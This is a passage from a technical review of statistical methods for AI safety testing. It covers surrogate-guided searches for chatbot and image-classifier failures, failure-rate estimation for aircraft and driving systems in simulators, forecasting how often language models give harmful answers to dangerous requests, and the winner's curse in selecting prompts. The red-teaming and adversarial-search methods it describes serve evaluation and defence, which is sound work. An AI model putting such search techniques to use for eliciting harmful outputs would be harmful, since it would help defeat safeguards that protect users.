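Reviewers could instead check a random sample of the failures, which takes little work. If they examined 100 of the 8,240 failures from the Bloom pool and judged 70 to be genuine, the 95% interval for the genuine share would be about 61% to 79%, so the evaluator could report between 5,000 and 6,500 genuine failures. The reviewers would also learn which kinds of error the classifier makes and could correct the classifier before the next search.

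### How different the failures are

Finding ten separate problems is more useful to a developer than finding a thousand versions of one failure. Each study measures variety among failures differently, and none of the measures counts underlying causes.

Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, was 51.6 on the Bloom pool for failures from random selection and 46.2 for those from the search with edits and input scores, so the search's failures were more varied in wording. But two paraphrases with few words in common count as different even if they exploit the same weakness.

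Huang and colleagues combine two measures. One is topic entropy,

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t) / log T,

where p(t) is the share of questions on topic t and T is the number of topics. It is 100% when the questions are evenly spread, and 68% when one of four topics has 70% of them and the others have 10% each. The second measure, D, uses embeddings and is higher when the questions' meanings are further apart. The overall score is

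½H + ½ min(D/2, 1).

Because the study scales D between 0 and 1, this score cannot exceed 0.75. Huang and colleagues say a score of 0.90 or more indicates highly distinct failures, but no method could reach it. Most of the generating methods scored 0.71 to 0.75, so close to the maximum that the scores hardly distinguish between them.

The diversity scores also seem to cover all the generated questions, including those the target answered correctly. The embedding measure uses 100 questions, more than the about 73 failures that unguided mathematics generation would produce in ten full runs. Topic entropy favours the bandit version by design, because that version carries one pattern of difficulty into many topics. It can therefore score highly on variety while repeatedly exposing the same weakness.

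A developer could test more directly whether the failures share a cause by fixing the model on a few of them. If that also fixed most of the others, the search had probably found the same problem many times.

### Image classifiers

A surrogate works best when the search has few dimensions, which is easier to arrange with images than with text. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) describes BayesWarp, a method that searches for small edits to an image that change a classifier's answer. BayesWarp first computes a saliency map, which marks the pixels with the most influence on the answer. It then edits only the regions around those pixels.

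BayesWarp places a coarse grid over these regions and adjusts the brightness in each cell. The grid has one cell for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, four for small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 16 for larger ones from ImageNet. A Gaussian process therefore learns from at most 16 cells instead of tens of thousands of pixels. At each step, the search uses an upper confidence bound to choose among 32 random candidate changes.

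The score that BayesWarp tries to maximise is

w × P(target class) − (1 − w) × P(original class),

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to a class, and w is the target class's share of the two probabilities added together. At first w is small, so the search mostly lowers the original class's probability. As the target class becomes more likely, the search puts more weight on raising its probability. After a fixed number of changes, it starts again from the original picture with a different target class. This forces it to look for several kinds of wrong answer.

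Duan and colleagues tested six networks, starting from 100 correctly classified pictures per dataset and allowing 10,000 changes to each picture. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, BayesWarp changed the classifier's answer for every picture. On MNIST, its best version succeeded for 47% and 49% of pictures on the two networks, compared with 21% and 24% for ADAPT, a method that tries to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. Some of these comparisons used the settings from the other methods' original papers for those methods, so the conditions were not always identical.

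One experiment replaced the Bayesian search with random changes, which should show how much the surrogate contributes. The number of failures found fell by 95.0% on each of the six networks. Separate measurements on networks of such different sizes would hardly ever agree to a tenth of a percentage point, and the paper does not explain the coincidence. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it as evidence for the surrogate.

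BayesWarp counts any changed answer as a failure, without checking whether the picture still shows the same thing. Duan and colleagues examined this afterwards by using CLIP, a model that represents the content of images as vectors, to compare each altered picture with its original. The similarity was at least 0.8 for 71% of the failures and below 0.6 for 7%. For the best competing method, 58% of the failures reached 0.8. But CLIP is itself a neural network, and a similarity score does not prove that the original label is still right.

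Retraining gives some independent evidence that the failures are useful. Further training on 1,000 of them raised accuracy on ordinary test pictures by 0.4 to 0.7 points in the three networks for which Duan and colleagues give exact figures. Training on pictures from AutoAttack, a standard tool for fooling classifiers, lowered it by 1.6 to 2.3 points.

### Capability maps and evolutionary search

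*Automated Capability Evaluation* (2025) applies active learning to a map of capabilities, such as separate mathematical skills, rather than to single questions. The evaluator measures the target's performance on some capabilities, and a surrogate predicts its performance on related ones. This works well for finding broad weaknesses, but each measurement averages over several questions, so it can hide a failure that only a few unusual inputs trigger. If the target gets 70% of 20 questions on a skill right, the standard error is about 10 points, so a skill that looks weak may need a second test.

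An evolutionary search keeps the tests with the worst results, makes new ones by altering or combining them, and repeats. *STELLAR* (2026) looks for failures in this way. Such a search adapts to the model's responses without a probabilistic surrogate, so there is no risk of choosing a bad kernel. But it doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, and it has to run every new test to find out whether the test is useful. A surrogate is therefore more attractive when each response is expensive and similar inputs give similar results.

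There is little direct evidence on which approach is better. Huang and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary method that aims for varied attacks, as very inefficient and criticise Bayesian red teaming for relying on Self-BLEU penalties, but they include neither method in their failure experiments. Lee and colleagues compare their search with random selection, the input-score ranking and two kinds of language-model generation, but not with an evolutionary search. The baselines in the BayesWarp study need access to a network's internal activations, so the study doesn't show which approach is better for a language model that outsiders can only query.

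A fair comparison would give every method the same target, failure classifier and number of queries. It would also count the calls to the generator and any earlier results used to train the surrogate. The guided versions of ProEval's generator, for instance, depend on other models' recorded scores, while the unguided version needs no historical data.

### Failures in a search and failures in use

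A single confirmed failure proves that the model can fail in that way, however the evaluator found it. The failure rate of a search measures only how good that search is at finding failures in that model. BlenderBot-3B, for example, failed on 41.2% of the messages that the search selected and edited, but on 0.8% of random messages from the Bloom pool. Even the 0.8% applies only to that pool, which may be very different from real conversations.

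Weights like those used in active testing usually cannot correct the failure rate from a search, because a search that always tests the highest-scoring candidate gives the others no chance of selection. When a language model writes questions in response to earlier results, there is also no defined population of questions to weight the results towards.

An evaluator can estimate how common a failure is by describing it in words and looking for it in a random sample of real conversations. If 1,000 conversations contain no example, the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is about 0.3%. At that rate, a widely used model could still fail many times. Bounding the frequency of a rarer failure takes a larger sample or the simulation methods in the next section.

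A search that finds no failures proves even less, because the surrogate may have directed it away from the dangerous inputs, or the classifier may have missed failures that the search reached. An evaluator can test for both problems by planting known failures in the pool, withholding their locations from the search, and counting how many it finds. This measures the search's sensitivity to failures like the planted ones, but the search could still miss a new kind of failure.

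## Estimating the probability of rare failures in simulators

Engineers who build aircraft and self-driving vehicles search for failures to fix, but they also need to know how often failures will occur. Regulators have to decide whether a system is safe enough to use, and developers need to check that a new version is safer than the last. A list of failures is not enough for either purpose, because a search can find hundreds of failures in a system that almost never fails in normal use. Much of this testing takes place in simulators, where a crash harms nobody and engineers can create rare situations on demand.

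### Why random testing is expensive

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw test inputs at random from the operating distribution p(x), which describes how often each situation comes up in use. Suppose the system passes all n tests. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

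If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 300. To show with the same confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million, an engineer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

Estimating a small failure probability p takes even more tests than bounding it. According to *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026), the number of random runs has to grow in proportion to 1/p. A standard error of one tenth of p requires about 100/p runs, or a million if the system fails once in 10,000 uses. At ten seconds per run, that would occupy one simulator for almost four months.

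The 3/n limit applies only to independent random tests. A search uses earlier results to pick each input, so 300 passes might come from 300 variations on one easy situation. If failures made up 5% of the operating distribution, 300 random tests would have about a two in ten million chance of missing them all, but a search that stayed in the wrong region would miss them every time. The limit also doesn't apply if developers repair the system and repeat the same 300 tests, because they have adapted the system to those tests.

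### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets the engineer test dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for it. The engineer draws inputs from another distribution q(x), called the proposal, and estimates the failure probability as

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the proposal makes an input 50 times as likely as it is in use, a failure on that input counts one fiftieth as much. LURE weights correct for deliberate choices in active testing in a similar way.

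Suppose fog affects 1% of landings, and a landing system fails in 40% of foggy landings and never in clear weather, so its overall failure rate is 0.40%. If half the tests are foggy, each failure in fog has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure in clear weather has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The engineer would expect 200 failures in 1,000 tests, all in fog, so the estimate would be 200 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.40%. The table also gives the results if the system fails in 0.1% of clear landings, which raises its true failure rate to 0.50%. Each entry is the long-run average of the estimate, plus or minus its standard error.

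| Share of the 1,000 tests in fog | No failures in clear weather (true rate 0.40%) | Some failures in clear weather (true rate 0.50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (random testing) | 0.40% ± 0.20 | 0.50% ± 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.40% ± 0.025 | 0.50% ± 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.40% ± 0.015 | 0.40% ± 0.015 |

If the system never fails in clear weather, testing in fog half the time reduces the standard error by a factor of about eight, so random testing would need about 62 times as many runs to be as precise. Rare failures in clear weather remove most of that gain, because each one is weighted 99 times as heavily as a failure in fog. If the engineer tests only in fog, the estimate is wrong whenever the system can fail in clear weather, even though its standard error is small. Importance sampling is unbiased only if the proposal could sample every input that could cause a failure.

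The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every test would then fail and carry the same weight, so the estimate would have no error. But the engineer would have to know every failure in advance to construct this proposal, so practical methods use a surrogate to approximate it.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines a search for failures with an estimate of their probability. The method needs only a pass-or-fail result from each test. It converts passes to large negative numbers and failures to large positive ones, fits a Gaussian process to them, and uses the logistic function to turn each prediction back into a failure probability f̂(x) between 0 and 1. The Gaussian process uses a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, the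 least smooth of the Matérn kernels in common use.

In each round, three acquisition functions choose one test each:

1. To cover the whole space, one function picks the input with the highest σ(x) p(x)^(1/αt), where σ(x) is the surrogate's uncertainty, t is the round and α is a constant. Early rounds favour common situations. With α = 1, an input that is a million times as common as another gets a million times the weight in round 1, but only 1.15 times the weight in round 100.
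2. To locate the edge of the failure region, another function replaces σ(x) in that formula with f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ(x). The product f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) is largest where the surrogate considers a pass and a failure equally likely.
3. To sample the failure region itself, the last function draws a random input from those that the surrogate predicts will fail, and favours the ones that are common in use. This approximates the ideal proposal.

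After the last round, Moss and colleagues use the surrogate to predict a pass or a failure at each point on a 500 × 500 grid. The estimated failure probability is the sum of p(x) over the points where failure is predicted, divided by the sum over all points.

This calculation takes almost no computing time, but it weights the surrogate's predictions rather than real test results. If the surrogate has missed a failure region, that region adds nothing to the estimate, however fine the grid is. The guarantee that importance sampling is unbiased therefore does not cover errors in the surrogate. For systems that may pass or fail on the same input, Moss and colleagues weight the observed results instead.

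#### Test problems

They first tried the method on three artificial problems, each with two inputs and a known failure probability. The table gives the error in the estimated probability, as a percentage of the true value, after 999 tests. Every row uses the same surrogate, so the differences come from the choice of tests. Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling are standard ways of spreading tests evenly.

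| Choice of tests | Representative | Squares | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 26.0% | 17.0% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube | 44.8% | 24.5% | 10.5% |
| Sobol sequence | 51.2% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58.2% | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| Three acquisition functions | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The adaptive choice was far better on two problems and slightly better than a plain grid on Mixture. Moss and colleagues ran ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, which draws inputs at random from the operating distribution, with up to 252,500 tests. Monte Carlo sampling never produced a usable estimate on the Representative problem, whereas their method needed roughly 100 tests.

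A smaller experiment on Squares, with 90 tests and five repeats, compared the three functions. The coverage function alone gave an error of 4.4%, almost as low as the 3.6% from all three together. The boundary function alone gave an error of 94%. Squares has two separate failure regions, and a search that only refines known boundaries can easily miss one of them. Adding the other two functions to coverage mainly helped to find more failures. With all three, 30% of the tests failed, compared with 4% for coverage alone.

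#### Runway detection

The practical case was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an automatic landing. Moss and colleagues generated the images with the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. They assumed that the angle is normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that the system is more likely to be needed close to the runway. A test failed if the network did not detect the runway.

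Of 999 tests, 571 failed, but the estimated failure probability in use was 0.58%. At that rate, 999 random tests would have found about six failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but nobody knows the true value. Ten thousand random runs in the same simulator would independently check the estimate, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.15 percentage points.

Two of the four researchers worked at Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft and funded the study. In the June 2024 version of the paper, the researchers write that the method was being used alongside the traditional procedures for aviation software to support the aircraft's certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They report no FAA decision, so the paper is evidence that a developer used the method, but not that a regulator accepted its estimates.

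### Mapping where a vehicle fails

*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) introduced GUARD, a method that divides driving situations into regions where a vehicle passes, fails or has an uncertain result. Each scenario, such as another car cutting in, has five adjustable numbers. The simulator returns the smallest distance between the vehicle and any other road user, and the vehicle fails if this distance is below 1 metre.

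A Gaussian process predicts the distance at untested settings. With mean μ(x), standard deviation σ(x) and threshold γ, the probability of a pass is

Φ( (μ(x) − γ) / σ(x) ).

GUARD labels a setting "pass" or "fail" if the probability of that result is at least α, and "uncertain" otherwise. With a threshold of 1 metre, a predicted distance of 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an 84% chance of passing. GUARD would label this setting "pass" if α = 0.7, the value in the main comparison, and "uncertain" if α = 0.9. It chooses each test with a level-set rule that favours settings whose predicted distance is uncertain and close to the threshold.

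Tu and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto tested this on ten scenarios with 1,000 simulated tests each. GUARD labelled 94% of the space as pass or fail and correctly identified 59% of the failures. The best of five other methods, a simple grid, identified 25%. Where GUARD predicted a pass, the vehicle failed in 5.9% of cases, compared with 16% to 24% for the other methods.

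These averages imply that GUARD labelled roughly a quarter of all the failures "pass" and about a sixth "uncertain". In the region labelled "pass", 5.9% of settings fail, so the label is far from proof of safety. Raising α would make the "pass" label more reliable but leave more of the space uncertain.

Three ordinary Bayesian optimisation rules for finding the worst case did almost as well as the level-set rule, identifying 49% to 52% of the failures. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because the failure regions were small, so even the worst failures were close to a boundary.

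GUARD's percentages are shares of the parameter space, not how often failures would occur in real driving. A failure region could cover 10% of the possible speeds and distances but come up in one drive in a million. GUARD is therefore better suited to comparing versions of a driving system than to estimating how often one will fail. When Tu and colleagues made the driving software more aggressive, the region labelled "fail" grew from 18.5% to 24.0% of the space, and a map of the two results showed which situations had become dangerous.

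### Combining cheap and costly simulations

In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo estimate a failure rate over 44,911 short recordings of driving on real roads. A simulator had replayed each recorded situation 32 times, with the behaviour of the vehicle and other road users varying between replays.

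The researchers measured danger by the time to collision, which is how soon two road users would collide if they kept their current motion. For each recording, the researchers took the lowest value in each replay, then the 25th percentile of those values across replays. A recording counted as a failure if this percentile was below 0.43 seconds. They chose this threshold so that 1% of the recordings, or about 449, would fail.

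A full test uses all 32 replays, and a partial test uses five of them. The surrogate treats the partial result as the full result plus a separate error, and models both the full result and the error with Gaussian processes. Its inputs are 12 numbers that summarise each recording.

If the surrogate gives a recording a failure probability of P(x), the uncertainty about whether it fails is P(x)(1 − P(x)). The acquisition function averages this uncertainty over all recordings, and the next test is the one expected to reduce the average most per unit of resources used. A test that uses fewer resources is chosen over a full one if it provides more than 5/32 of the full test's expected reduction.

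The search was limited to 50 full tests. Sinha and colleagues then drew about 2,246 recordings for full testing, with probabilities proportional to P(x)^2.5, and estimated the failure rate by importance sampling. Because this last step weights real simulator results, as LURE does with benchmark answers, a poor surrogate does not bias the estimate. This makes the step safer than relying on a grid of predictions, but it accounts for nearly all of the testing.

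| How recordings were sampled for the final estimate | Share of all failures found | Standard error, relative to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 4.8% | 37% |
| Difficulty scores from earlier software versions | 5.1% | 23% |
| Surrogate with full tests only | 38.8% | 10% |
| Surrogate with cheap and full tests | 51.1% | 9% |

The low-compute tests clearly helped to find failures but made little difference to the precision of the estimated rate. Sinha and colleagues report a variance 15 times lower than for Monte Carlo sampling. However, their random baseline gave each recording a random score and sampled according to the scores, which probably added unnecessary variance. Its relative standard error was 37%, whereas a plain random sample of 2,246 recordings would contain about 22 failures and have a relative standard error of about 21%. Compared with a plain random sample,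 the method has about five times lower variance and finds about ten times as many failures.

Later methods in general engineering address weaknesses of these early designs. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* uses the same runs to train the surrogate and to construct the proposal, so neither needs separate runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, propose an importance-sampling estimator with an error bound that holds at a stated confidence level for a finite number of samples. An ordinary standard error is only approximate and can be far too small when a few large weights dominate.

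### Why language models are harder

The vehicle and aircraft studies had advantages that an evaluator of a language model usually lacks:

| Study | Inputs | Assumed distribution of inputs | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss and colleagues | 2 numbers | Distributions chosen by the researchers | The network misses the runway |
| Tu and colleagues | 5 numbers per scenario | None, since all settings count equally | Distance below 1 metre |
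| Sinha and colleagues | 12 numbers per recording | 44,911 recorded drives | Time to collision below 0.43 seconds |

A few numbers cannot describe a prompt, and most evaluators cannot say how often each kind will occur. Evaluators must also judge whether an answer is harmful, whereas a simulator can measure a distance exactly.

One part of the problem has a known distribution: the model's answers to a fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so an evaluator with access to its parameters can calculate importance weights exactly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from an altered version of the model that is more likely to misbehave, then reweight them to estimate how often the original model would. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10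 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

Angell and colleagues used an AI judge to grade Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 313 harmful requests. When the model gave only its single most probable answer to each request, the judge flagged 1.6% of the requests as producing a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, the judge flagged 74.0% at least once. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and even a judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once through its errors alone.

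The risk also depended heavily on wording. Another model had an estimated probability of about one in a million of answering one request harmfully, but among 25 rewordings with the same meaning, the highest estimate was 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will fail in use.

### Forecasting from the highest risks in a sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the highest risk among many prompts from a much smaller sample. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic. They measure the probability pᵢ that each sampled prompt produces a particular harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score,

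ψᵢ = −log(−log pᵢ).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

for high enough scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the highest risk among n prompts, they extend the line to S = 1/n.

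Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% each have a risk of at least one in a million and the riskiest 0.1% have a risk of at least one in 10,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast risk is therefore 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

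Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000.

The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the 72% figure, the ones outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

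Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text. This takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error in that experiment was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the method correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

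Unlike a surrogate, this method needs no measure of similarity between prompts. But it assumes that the sample and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ. Users who try to misuse a model will change their prompts in response to its refusals. The line also cannot predict a kind of failure that no prompt in the sample comes close to triggering.

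Angell and colleagues tested a similar forecast on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. The forecast also covered only about 2.3 times as many prompts as the sample.

### The gap between simulator and world

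Every probability estimated in a simulator depends on how well the simulator reproduces reality. Simulated runway images may lack the glare or dirt of real ones, and the background traffic in Tu and colleagues' tests followed a standard formula, which real drivers do not. Both groups describe the difference between simulation and reality as an open problem. In the Waymo study, the full set of 32 replays counted as the truth, so the method could correct errors in the tests that needed less computation, but not errors those tests shared with the replays.

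Situations missing from a simulator can matter more than any sampling error. Suppose a simulator gives a landing system a failure rate of one in a million, with a very narrow confidence interval. Suppose also that one real landing in 10,000 involves low sun on a wet runway, a combination the simulator never includes, and that the system fails in half of those landings. Its true failure rate is then about 51 in a million.

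The assumed operating distribution can be wrong too. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends largely on it and recommend learning it from flight data. If the standard deviation of the approach angle were 1 degree instead of 0.5, approaches steeper than 4.5 degrees would be about 50 times as common, and the estimated failure rate could change greatly even with a perfect surrogate.

Real tests can check some simulator estimates. If the runway detector failed on 0.58% of approaches, 1,000 real approaches would have only a 0.3% chance of producing no failures, so seeing none would suggest that the simulator's estimate was too high. Moss and colleagues propose flying a selection of the simulated conditions and comparing the results, though pilots could safely fly only some of them. For a rate of one in a million, the 3/n rule means that even 3 million real landings without a failure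 would only just support the claim.

An evaluator can run the actual language model instead of a simulation of it, which removes one source of error for simple questions and answers. The test prompts may still differ from those of real users. Simulation error also returns when evaluators test agents in simulated offices, shops or computer networks, because the agents may behave differently in real ones.

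## Why the most extreme score a search finds is misleading

Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of failing each time it runs on any of 100 inputs, and an evaluator runs every input ten times. No input is worse than the others, but the highest observed failure rate will be about 55% on average. There is a 96% chance that at least one input fails five or more times.

A result selected for being extreme tends to look more extreme than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects any search that reports its worst failure or best prompt, even if every test was fair and the grader made no mistakes.

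### Fresh runs and shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to rerun the selected input and report only the new scores, because the luck that got the input selected does not carry over.

| Reported failure rate | Long-run average (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|
| The ten runs used to select the input | 55% |
| Those ten runs combined with ten fresh ones | 38% |
| Ten fresh runs of the selected input | 20% |
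| Highest rate after ten fresh runs of each of the top ten inputs | 41% |

Adding the fresh runs to the old ones removes only half of the bias. Rerunning the top ten inputs and reporting the highest new rate reintroduces the bias, because the evaluator has again selected the highest of several noisy results. An estimate from ten fresh runs is also imprecise, with a standard error of 12.6 percentage points. A hundred runs would reduce the standard error to 4 points.

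Shrinkage can reduce the bias without new runs. A surrogate whose prior correctly assumes that all inputs have the same true rate would estimate 20% for each of them. An evaluator can learn from the data that the inputs do not differ, since the 100 observed rates vary only about as much as expected by chance with ten runs per input. If the evaluator mistakenly estimated a standard deviation of 5 points for the true rates, the estimate for the selected input would still fall to about 25%. But a prior standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier Gaussian process example, would lower it only to about 42%.

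Suppose the true failure rates do differ, following a beta distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest observed rate then averages 68%, but the true rate of that input averages 39%. The correct prior is equivalent to adding 3 failures and 12 passes to each input's results, so an input that fails 7 of 10 runs gets an estimate of (7 + 3) / (10 + 15) = 40%. If the surrogate is well specified, estimates shrunk in this way are right on average even for the selected input, because they already use all the information that led to its selection. Any single estimate can still be wrong.

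### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the same problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They proved that even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option's true value is on average lower than its estimate whenever the analyst might choose wrongly. This happens because the winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is right on average, and the best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one. They also showed that ranking the options by their posterior means removes this average shortfall if the prior is right.

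In one simulation, the true values of three options were a fixed gap apart, and each estimate had a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) later published a *Correction to* the paper, because an error in the simulation had made the disappointment look too small:

| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment (corrected) | Figure printed in 2006 |
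|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Disappointment is the winning estimate minus the true value of the chosen option, but the printed figures closely match the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call the first quantity the selective winner's curse and the second the global winner's curse. The selective curse minus the global curse is the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. With a gap of 1, the regret is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32.

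The best correction depends on which of these quantities matters. In simulated experiments, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting, which selects on one part of the data and evaluates on another, gave the least bias when the options were similar. The uncorrected estimate was best when the options differed greatly. It was also best for deciding which option to use, because it uses all the data. An evaluator can therefore choose a prompt using all the available results, but needs new results to report how good the prompt is.

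Bayesian optimisation has the same problem inside its loop if expected improvement takes the best observed result as its target. *Winners curse in Bayesian optimisation* (2023) shows this with a textbook exercise.

### Reused test sets

The bias can grow much faster when each test depends on earlier results. Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant submits 100 sets of random answers. The highest score will average about 54%. If the participant then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and submits the majority answer to each question, that submission would score about 60% on the competition's questions and 50% on new ones.

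The largest error across k submissions, each scored on n questions, grows in proportion to √(log k / n) if the submissions are fixed in advance, and to √(k / n) if they are designed to exploit the feedback.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied this problem in 2015, in work that includes *The reusable holdout*. A reusable holdout answers each query with the training result if it roughly agrees with the held-out result. Otherwise it gives the held-out result plus random noise, so each answer reveals little about individual held-out examples. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) summarise the group's results for k adaptive queries on n held-out examples. One algorithm has an error that grows only with a power of log k, but the algorithm needs an impractical amount of computation. A faster algorithm's error scales roughly as k^(1/5) / n^(2/5). Other researchers proved, under a standard assumption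 about computational hardness, that no efficient method can stay accurate for many more than n² adaptive queries.

Blum and Hardt avoided this limit by requiring an accurate score only for each participant's best submission, which is enough for a competition. Their algorithm, the Ladder, displays a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a margin η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. The displayed score can therefore change only about 1/η times, which limits how much a participant can learn about the hidden answers.

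Blum and Hardt proved that, with their Ladder algorithm, the error in a leaderboard's displayed best score is at most of the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) for k submissions scored on n test examples, however the participant adapts to earlier scores. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even when the submissions are fixed in advance.

The guarantee is loose on a small benchmark. For 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, the theorem guarantees only that the error is within about 33 points, with 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. On real submissions to one Kaggle competition, where participants had overfitted little, the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's own. Participants can also weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derived a bound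 in which the number of test examples needed is proportional to the number of accounts.

### The best prompt and the procedure that found it

Developers often let a program try many prompts for a language model and keep the one with the highest score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, a paper from May 2026, distinguish two things that the result might mean. One is the observed score of the winning prompt. The other is the expected score of the whole tuning procedure on fresh questions,

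θ(B) = E[score of the returned prompt on a new question],

where B is the tuning budget. The average covers the questions used for tuning, the tuner's random choices and the new question. A developer who plans to rerun the same tuner on future tasks needs θ(B).

The SIREN method starts after the tuner has finished and produced a shortlist of prompts. It randomly splits questions that the tuner never saw into two halves. Scores on one half set a weight for each prompt, and the estimate is the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. SIREN repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.

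SIREN computes its confidence interval with a multiplier bootstrap, which randomly reweights each question's contribution 2,000 times, without rerunning the tuner, and measures how much the estimate varies. A question's contribution includes its effect on both the prompts' weights and their held-out scores.

#### Simulations and MMLU-Pro

In simulations, the highest score overstated true performance by more as the number of candidates grew. The 95% intervals from SIREN's smooth weights contained the true value between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time. When the method instead picked a single winner in each split, this coverage fell to 89.8% for nearly tied prompts.

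Zhang and colleagues then tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With two tuners and four budgets, this gave 176 combinations. The table shows the difference between each reported score and a reference value, in percentage points, and how often the method correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

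| Questions and tuner | Winner's score minus reference | SIREN minus reference | Correct direction, winner | Correct direction, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

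These figures overstate SIREN's advantage because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule. At the setting used in the experiments, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, so if a prompt really is better than average, its score will look biased by comparison.

A fairer analysis compared each method with the fresh-data score of its own rule. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 points for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. Most of the 1 to 3 points in the table must therefore come from the difference between deploying the best prompt and deploying a mixture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the table's comparison mixes estimation error with the choice of rule.

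#### What the fixed shortlist guarantees

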